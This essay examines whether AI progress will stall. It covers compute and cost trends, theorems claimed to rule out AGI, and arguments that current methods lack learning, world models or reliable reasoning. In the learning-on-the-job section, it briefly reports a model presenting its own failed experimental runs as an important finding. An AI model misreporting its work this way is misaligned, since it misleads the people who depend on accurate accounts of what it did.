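At current rates, g = 5 and p = 1.49, so spending has to grow about 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in training costs is close, at 3.5 times a year. At 3.4 times a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in 5.7 years. That would take 4.3 years if chips stopped improving in price-performance, and more than 13 if they kept improving at the current rate but compute grew only 2.5 times a year.

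A trillion dollars is well above the $582 billion that companies worldwide invested in AI in 2025, by Lynch's figures, but small next to the roughly $60 trillion that employers pay workers each year. Epoch AI argues that investors could rationally spend trillions on systems that replaced even part of that labour. Whether they will depends on intermediate results, because a scaling law is not enough to persuade anyone to lend a trillion dollars. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would raise its annual spending from about $40 billion to about $640 billion.

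Money therefore seems likely to limit further scaling around the end of the decade, unless revenue grows almost as fast as spending. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment, chips, data and energy can all stay on trend until then. The first credible reason it lists why they might not is a change in investor sentiment.

### Is the newer kind of progress more expensive?

If pretraining becomes too costly, developers can put more into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as OpenAI did in 2024. Toby Ord argues that both improve models less than pretraining does for the same compute. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. From OpenAI's published charts for o1, Ord concluded that matching the gain from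 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

Companies could ignore the cost of scaling up reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the budget. When reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of a model's training cost, multiplying it by ten raises the total by 9%. When it accounts for half, the same tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. Longer reasoning, by contrast, costs the company money every time somebody asks a question.

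Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of where the recent gains came from. A reader commenting on it suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizon. If one model spends $10 on each one-hour task and its successor spends $20 on each two-hour task, the cost per hour of equivalent human work is unchanged, and longer reasoning is as good value as before. If the successor spends $40, that hourly cost has doubled and progress is becoming less affordable.

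That seems the right comparison, because longer tasks are worth more, which a chart of total cost doesn't show. Ord's point about reinforcement learning still holds, because training costs come before any revenue. Even affordable reasoning needs chips, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's ability to supply them.

### Two verdicts from Stanford

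The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts every five years where the field stands, published its third report in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists as the first finding that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning. Constantin adds that the panel considers new high-quality data scarce and compute for leading models too expensive, and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models. The panel also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way".

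Seven months earlier, the AI Index had listed as its first finding that AI capability "is not plateauing". It said progress was accelerating and cited SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark on which the best score rose in one year from 60% of the human level to nearly 100%.

AI100's verdict is about inputs, while the AI Index's is about results. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, helped to produce both reports, and the AI Index also has pages on the shortage of data. Neither verdict is conclusive. SWE-bench Verified was nearly saturated by then, and one year's rise on it is weak evidence of acceleration. The AI100 panel's description fits 2024 and 2025 better than late 2026, when training runs were still growing and OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling quickly again. The panel warned that its report would be out of date on publication. Nor did it forecast a plateau, since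 it expected the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continued.

### If compute grows more slowly

A shortage of any of these inputs would most likely slow the growth of compute. The scaling formula suggests that halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times as much effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods.

| Growth in compute per year | Gain from better methods per year | Time to halve reducible loss |
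|---|---|---|
| 5 times (recent trend) | 3 times | 20 months |
| 2.5 times (growth in new chip capacity) | 3 times | 27 months |
| 1.49 times (flat spending, better chips) | 3 times | 36 months |
| 1.49 times | 1.5 times | 67 months |

Halving the growth multiple slows pretraining progress surprisingly little, because better methods account for much of it. Even with flat spending, progress would continue at a little over half its former speed. The last row shows the most worrying case, in which better methods depend on larger runs, as Gundlach's results suggest. A freeze in budgets would then slow the improvement in methods too, and pretraining would advance at less than a third of its recent pace.

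*Slowdown After 2028*, another forum analysis, predicts something similar. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out, so the next increase in scale comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT will take 20 to 25 years. If AI has not reached some crucial threshold before this slowdown, it might take decades to do so. The argument also depends on reasoning training drawing mostly on abilities the base model already has, since otherwise developers could keep improving models without larger pretraining runs. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle whether reasoning training works this way, because the models that produced them had both much more reasoning training and a much better base model.

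## Mathematical arguments that general intelligence is out of reach

Shortages of chips, power and money can slow AI down or make it too expensive, but a proof that no machine could reach general intelligence would set a hard limit. A few writers claim to have such a proof, and others have proved theorems about language models that seem to support the same conclusion.

The mathematics in these arguments is mostly sound, but people usually make mistakes when they apply it to real machines. Three questions help to find those mistakes. Does the theorem concern the worst possible case, or the cases a system would typically meet? Would the same reasoning rule out human intelligence? Does the theorem cover a system that can use tools and check its own work?

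### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. For each such system S, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G, S could also prove that this proof exists, which would contradict G. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

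The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against thinking machines in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended versions of it in two books. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out Lucas's reasoning, which comes to this:

1. Any machine that produces arithmetical truths corresponds to a formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
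3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that the human mind can do.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new G. Tools don't help either, since a machine and its tools together make a larger machine, which also has its own G.

The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's theorem shows that G is true if S is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. That may be a reasonable assumption for a simple system, but Lucas needs it for any system that might describe a human mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* reports a wide consensus that such arguments fail.

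People may not even be consistent. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it took 11 years for Percy Heawood to expose the flaw. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people give up when they notice them. Penrose similarly said that only "unassailable" truths count. But a machine can also make mistakes and correct them, and such a machine is not the consistent theorem-prover that the second premise describes.

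Humans have the same kind of blind spot. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, the sentence is true, and he has missed a truth that anyone else can state. Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, concluded that a person could be a machine without being able to find out which one. Gödel thought that the mind surpasses any finite machine, but he admitted that his theorems left open the possibility that some mathematical problems are beyond people too.

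Even if Lucas were right, we would learn little about whether AI will plateau. He claimed only that the mind beats any given machine in one respect, and G is an extremely complicated formula that matters to almost nobody outside logic. Penrose goes further and concludes that mathematical understanding in general is not computation. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that machines can do a good deal of research mathematics, whether or not they have this understanding.

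Recent papers mostly make more modest use of Gödel. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) builds on his work but explicitly does not try to separate AI from human reasoning. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) denies that machines have a special blind spot. It argues that arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the mathematician David Hilbert's sense, which concerns the derivations a system can actually produce. The single sentence Gödel used to express consistency remains unprovable.

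*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) makes a bolder argument by applying a Gödel-type theorem directly to a language model. The theorem requires that the model never derive both a statement and its negation. The paper treats this condition as met because a model that always picks the most likely next token produces exactly one output in a given run. But a predictable output can still contradict itself, as when a program always prints "it is raining and it is not raining."

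### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a kind of computation, but argue that learning to imitate it from data would take an impossible amount of time and data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

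Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be as small as one divided by a power of n. If the behaviour is a yes or a no, situations have 100 bits and the margin is 1/n², then 50.01% accuracy is enough. The method doesn't even have to succeed every time. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that a set of data either follows a short rule perfectly or follows no short rule better than chance. Finding out which is intractable, as the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022.
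2. A fast method for Ingenia's problem would make this easy. One could run it on the data, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and see whether it beat chance.
3. So Ingenia's problem has no fast method.
4. Building human-level AI from human data means solving Ingenia's problem.
5. So building human-level AI from human data is intractable.

Intractable here means that the resources needed grow faster than any fixed power of n. The intractability claim assumes that the hardest problems in a class called NP have no fast solution, which most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that an AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call existing systems decoys.

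The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied within weeks in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). He points out that the proof concerns a method that must work on every source of data that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that scramble their output like a code. Human behaviour is one source, and it is highly structured. Records of human chess games, for example, follow the rules of chess. The fourth premise is therefore unproved.

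Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, which programs have already learned to do. The mathematics stays the same when "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet". The same proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. A procedure that simply printed this program would immediately solve Ingenia's problem for human data. Engineers can't use this procedure because nobody knows the program, but its existence means that the difficulty comes from demanding one method for every possible source of data. The theorem is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how hard the problem is for human data.

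Language models also seem to meet the theorem's very low standard for at least one human behaviour, writing. Chinchilla's loss of about 1.94 means that it typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 14%, whereas a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues would probably answer that the resemblance to human behaviour disappears under rigorous testing, or as situations become more complex. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't establish.

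Children are a problem for the argument too, because they learn to behave like people from a few years of examples. Evolution has given their brains a useful inductive bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others. Engineers can also build biases into machines. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved engineers can't find good enough ones.

People can carry out algorithms whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know the algorithm, and one might try to repair the proof by citing this ability. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and the algorithm may be much easier to learn if the data include the written steps. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any method, so their result would cover tools and self-checking if the fourth premise held.

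### No free lunch

A family of older results, the no-free-lunch theorems, expresses the need for inductive bias more generally. People sometimes use them against the whole idea of a general learner:

1. Averaged over every possible rule linking inputs to outputs, all learning methods do equally well on inputs they have not seen.
2. A general intelligence would have to learn better than other methods whatever the problem.
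3. So general intelligence is impossible.

Suppose that ten yes-or-no facts describe each case, which makes 1,024 possible cases, and that a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answer for 1,000 of them. The remaining 24 answers have about 16.8 million possible combinations, all of which fit what the learner has seen. Any method of predicting these answers gets an average of 12 right across all the combinations, so even a brilliant scientist would do no better than someone flipping a coin.

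The average is misleading because nearly all of those combinations have no pattern. The world that people and machines deal with is much more regular, and Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular computable rule. The theorems would rule out human intelligence just as firmly if the second premise were a fair description of it. Tools change the situation only by supplying more facts. If a system can look up one of the 24 answers or test it by experiment, that case is no longer unseen.

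The theorems rule out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but general intelligence only has to cover the cognitive work that people do.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The theorems about transformers are more relevant to existing systems, since most language models are transformers. A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token. The argument for a limit is:

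1. The number of layers stays the same however long the input is.
2. Some problems require a chain of dependent steps that grows with the input.
3. So a transformer that answers immediately will fail on long enough versions of these problems.
4. A general intelligence must be able to solve them.
5. So a transformer cannot be generally intelligent.

For example, a ball starts under the first of five cups, and someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 5 and 2, then 1 and 4. We can track the ball step by step by writing down its position after each swap, which gives 3, 5, 5, 2, 2, so it ends under cup 2. Each position depends only on the previous position and the current swap, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 equally easy steps.

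A network that has to answer at once needs a shortcut. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs in one round, the pairs into fours in the next, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps, but a million swaps need 20, so a network with a fixed number of layers can only handle sequences up to a certain length this way. Cleverer shortcuts exist for some puzzles, but under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of cup swaps of every length.

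Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because the model can use what it has already written as input to later steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the added computational power depends on the number of steps.

| Steps written for an input of length n | Steps if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
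| None | 0 | Cannot follow every process of the cup-swapping kind |
| About log n | 10 | Slightly more at best |
| About n | 1,000 | Can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Can also tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

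The negative results in the table depend on unproved conjectures. The positive results concern a slightly idealised transformer, and they show that suitable connection strengths exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that very long chains of reasoning would probably take too much computation to be practical. Still, the argument against transformers fails at its third step for any model that reasons in writing. In its survey of later work, *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result for networks that calculate with limited precision.

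A model with access to a computer can solve this even more easily by writing a short program that tracks the ball and running it on a million swaps. People are in much the same position, because nobody can take in 1,000 swaps at a glance, but most people could follow them with pencil and paper.

Writing out the steps can also help when the number of layers is not the main difficulty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through the word letter by letter and found the single D. Whether current models reason dependably in practice is a separate, experimental question.

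### Must language models state falsehoods?

Researchers call it a hallucination when a model states something plausible but false. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, offer a proof that no design or training method can eliminate hallucinations:

1. A language model is a computable function that gives an answer to every question.
2. For any such model, there is a computable set of correct answers that differs from the model's answers on infinitely many questions.
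3. Any difference from the correct answers is a hallucination.
4. So every language model hallucinates.

The proof uses diagonalisation. We list all the models in some family and all the questions, then choose a correct answer to question 1 that differs from model 1's answer, a correct answer to question 2 that differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, and with a small change, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

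The "truth" in this proof is a list drawn up to contradict the models. Nothing suggests that chemistry or tax law is like that. The same construction would make a person hallucinate too, if a computer could in principle reproduce that person's answers. It also covers a model with tools, provided the whole system is computable. Saying "I don't know" doesn't help, because in the proof each question has exactly one correct answer and anything else is an error.

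*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by finding one set of acceptable answers on which all models fail infinitely often. As its title indicates, errors can still be very rare in use. People will only ask a finite number of questions, and for any finite list of questions with definite answers, some program answers them all correctly.

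Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala took a statistical approach in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which comes closer to what models do in practice. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from a pattern. The argument is:

1. Some arbitrary facts appear only once in the training data, which suggests that many others do not appear at all.
2. Pretraining rewards a model for being calibrated, which means roughly that it gives different kinds of statement about as much probability as they deserve.
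3. A calibrated model therefore gives some probability to statements about birthdays it has never seen.
4. It cannot know which dates are right, so most of these statements are false.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

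sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once, |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A question about a birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. With 100 million examples, sr at 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, it falls below zero and is uninformative.

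Unlike the diagonal proof, this result describes a typical situation. People face the same problem when they have to guess a stranger's birthday. But the result depends on calibration, and a model can avoid errors by being less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

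The original framework is also a poor guide to the limits of intelligence because of how it defines a fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a fact in this framework is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a model counts as hallucinating whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even a correct new theorem.

Models still guess after later training, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 90% sure, and taking off 9 points for each mistake. The same guess would then average 0.6 −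 0.4 × 9, or −3 points, so declining would be better because it would still score zero. A search engine can supply many missing facts, but when a search finds nothing, ordinary marking still rewards a guess.

### What the theorems imply for reliability

No system can give a correct answer to every possible question. If a system lacks the information it needs, it has to guess, decline or find out more. Despite its title, *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also presents its results as conditional trade-offs between desirable properties, and compares them with Gödel's theorem only as an analogy.

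Checking can greatly improve this trade-off. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a separate checker accepts every correct answer and catches 99% of the wrong ones. If the system gives only the answers the checker accepts, it declines 9.9% of the questions, and about 0.11% of the answers it gives are wrong, an error rate about 90 times lower than the model's own.

Checking has mathematical limits as well. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no checker can settle every question about every piece of software. Checkers can still verify many particular programs, and engineers can choose to write programs that are easy to verify. A proof in a formal language is even easier to check, because a computer can go through it line by line, however hard it was to find. A business plan or a medical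 diagnosis has no such checker, so the calculation above may be far too optimistic for much of the work people do.

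## Whether current methods lack something general intelligence needs

No theorem rules out artificial general intelligence, but current methods could still be unable to produce it. Many researchers think that language models lack something people have and that more compute will never provide it, though they disagree about what is missing. Most of their proposals come with predictions about what AI will fail to do, and some of these have already turned out wrong.

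In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The implications of that answer depend on what counts as a current approach. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), agrees that pretraining ever larger transformers is not enough. But it points out that developers have since added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, and it suggests that further additions might turn today's methods into AGI. So even if the AAAI majority is right about pretraining, it could be wrong about what AI companies will build. Doubts about scaling didn't make researchers think AGI was far off, either. In a 2023 survey cited in *Artificial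 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's median.

### Learning a new skill from little experience

François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. In his view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system skill by training it on enough data. On this account, a language model mostly recombines patterns from its training and should fail when a task requires something new.

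Chollet predicted that larger pretraining runs would barely improve scores on his ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training. On ARC-AGI-1, larger pretraining runs did barely help. GPT-3 solved none of the tasks in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, solved about 5% in 2024. But a different method helped a lot. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 76%.

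ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. Players must explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan their moves (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). People can solve all of the games. A blog post from that spring, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to ARC Prize's official scores, the gap lasted less than six months.

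| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The foundation was also wrong to expect that AI would need many more moves than people, even in games AI solved. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human players were roughly 500 members of the public. But Astra was far more expensive. Its best run cost about $19,000, whereas the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted.

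The foundation does not regard this as proof of AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. A weaker form of Chollet's argument also still holds. GPT-5.6 had nearly mastered the grids when it scored 7.8% on the games, and Inkling 2 Small still fails at the games, whereas a person who is good at the grids doesn't need more training to play a simple game. If people find a fourth ARC test easy but Astra's successors initially score near zero, developers are probably still adding skills one kind at a time. If those models do well on the day the test is released, it will be hard to argue that they can't learn anything new.

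### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks that language models learn from the wrong material. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes (16,000 waking hours at 20 million bytes a second), about 50 times more than the text used to train a large language model in early 2024. He wants machines to learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel. Such a machine could plan by predicting the results of its actions.

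In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. Language models were answering such questions correctly within a year. His comparison of bytes also has a problem, because people who are blind from birth become generally intelligent with far less sensory data. They have touch and hearing, but the quantity of visual data can't be what matters most.

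In January 2025 LeCun made the bolder prediction that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. Nothing that has happened since makes this look likely, but the five years don't end until 2030.

Robots provide a fairer test of physical understanding than questions about tables. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's approach, learned from more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. In 2025 it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65–80% of attempts. That is encouraging for so little robot data, but cleaning a kitchen is much harder, and in February 2026 Bengio's group still listed useful household work among the things AI could not do. Google and other companies build robot controllers on top of models trained on language and images, so a good household robot would not necessarily show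 that LeCun is right. Evaluators have also started to test general models on robots directly. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) reports that independent testers gave Astra a robot arm in September 2026.

Slow progress in robotics can be explained by how long physical trial and error takes, without assuming that current methods lack something. One robot needs about a week to make ten thousand one-minute attempts at a task, and some attempts break things, whereas a data centre can run ten thousand attempts at writing a short program within about an hour. Simulators help, but they are least accurate for things like cloth, food and clutter, which much of housework involves.

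### Reliable reasoning

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks learn to imitate correct reasoning but don't learn to apply a rule in every case, the way a calculator does. He predicts that they will keep failing on longer versions of problems they seem to understand.

Apple researchers appeared to confirm this in June 2025 with a paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 and 10 take 1,023. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both failed completely beyond a certain difficulty. As the puzzles approached that point,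 the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure did not help.

Critics soon found mistakes. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. The models also had to print every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. The Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, which would not fit even at two tokens a move. Alex Lawsen, who wrote the best-known reply, asked models for a program that prints the moves, and they wrote one correctly.

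The length limit does not explain everything, because models were already failing at around 8 to 10 discs. When a Spanish team repeated the tests and let models answer in stages, the models still had trouble at about 8 discs. The team also found that models could solve river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers once it removed the puzzles that were impossible to solve.

A small, steady error rate would also look like a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, with no corrections, finishes 5 discs in 73% of attempts, 7 discs in 28%, and 10 discs almost never. This suggests that the models could apply the rule, but not reliably enough. Engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They asked a small language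 model for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. Because they supplied the strategy and divided up the work, the result showed that reliability was achievable, but not that the model could have organised the work alone.

Astra does more of that organising itself. When it played ARC-AGI-3, it invented a compact notation for objects, rules and planned moves. With access to a computer, it wrote separate programs for navigating a maze, fighting guards and predicting patrols, then checked their predictions against the game. ARC Prize notes that the human testers had no such tools. Marcus had already claimed in July 2025 that models which write and run code vindicate him, because code is symbolic. He is partly right, because explicit symbols do make these systems more reliable. But he had expected researchers would have to build in the symbolic part, whereas neural networks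 learned to write it themselves.

In December 2024 Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, which looks feasible given the ARC results. Another is turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Linford reported in September 2026 that AI agents had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The list also includes writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, which no program can grade.

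### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main gap is that models do not improve with experience as employees do. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions. A model's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns at work has to fit into its notes or the text it can see.

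Ilya Sutskever made a related argument on Patel's podcast in November 2025. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. In his view, they are dramatically worse than people at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar tasks. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then stall, although companies might still earn enormous revenue.

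In June 2025 Patel put even odds on AI being able, by 2028, to do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. There is already some evidence relevant to these forecasts.

The best models now learn very well within a single session, provided the software lets them remember. According to ARC Prize, Astra at low reasoning effort scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes and 98.0% when the software also preserved its reasoning. The lower score was therefore largely due to forgetting rather than poor learning.

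A job lasts much longer than a game, and for jobs the evidence favours Patel. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of the organisation's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas a staff designer made a clean one. Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low token limit that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A new employee might make either mistake once but would remember the correction. The model will repeat the mistake next month unless somebody has saved the lesson where the model will read it.

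Genewein and colleagues call learning beyond the length of a model's working text a large open problem, but say many researchers are trying to solve it within current methods. Better notes or frequent retraining might be enough. The claim that current methods lack this ability has held up better than any similar claim about what they are missing.

### Forming new concepts

Current models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into useful concepts such as force, cause and energy. Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher, thinks these models may therefore be unable to form such concepts from raw observation. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Lerchner and their colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the science known before Newton, could reason its way to general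 relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That seems plausible, but almost no individual person could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took many people with instruments more than two centuries. The fair comparison is between a scientific community and a large group of models that can run experiments, and the paper suggests that such groups might get past the barrier. It also places the barrier between human-level AI and something far more capable. Most jobs never require inventing a concept like force, so a machine could meet the definition of general intelligence without doing so.

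The argument implies that AI will master existing human knowledge much faster than it adds to it. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are the best evidence so far, and they mostly contradict this. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, Astra was scoring 97.6%, according to Latent Space. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten problems taken from current research, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

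Several of the year's results were new to everyone, unlike the answers to benchmark problems. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Genewein and colleagues list the last two among the feats that might soon cost a few dollars to repeat.

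These proofs refute the claim that models can only repeat what people have worked out. They are weaker evidence against the claim that models recombine existing concepts, since a new proof can be a clever arrangement of known methods. In one case, the origin of the ideas is also disputed. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

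The search for unusual elliptic curves shows more clearly what AI did not contribute. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all of its solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number. High ranks are extremely rare. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by only one in the next 18 years. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31, which took days, according to Bischoff in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Other searchers have since found three curves of rank at least 32.

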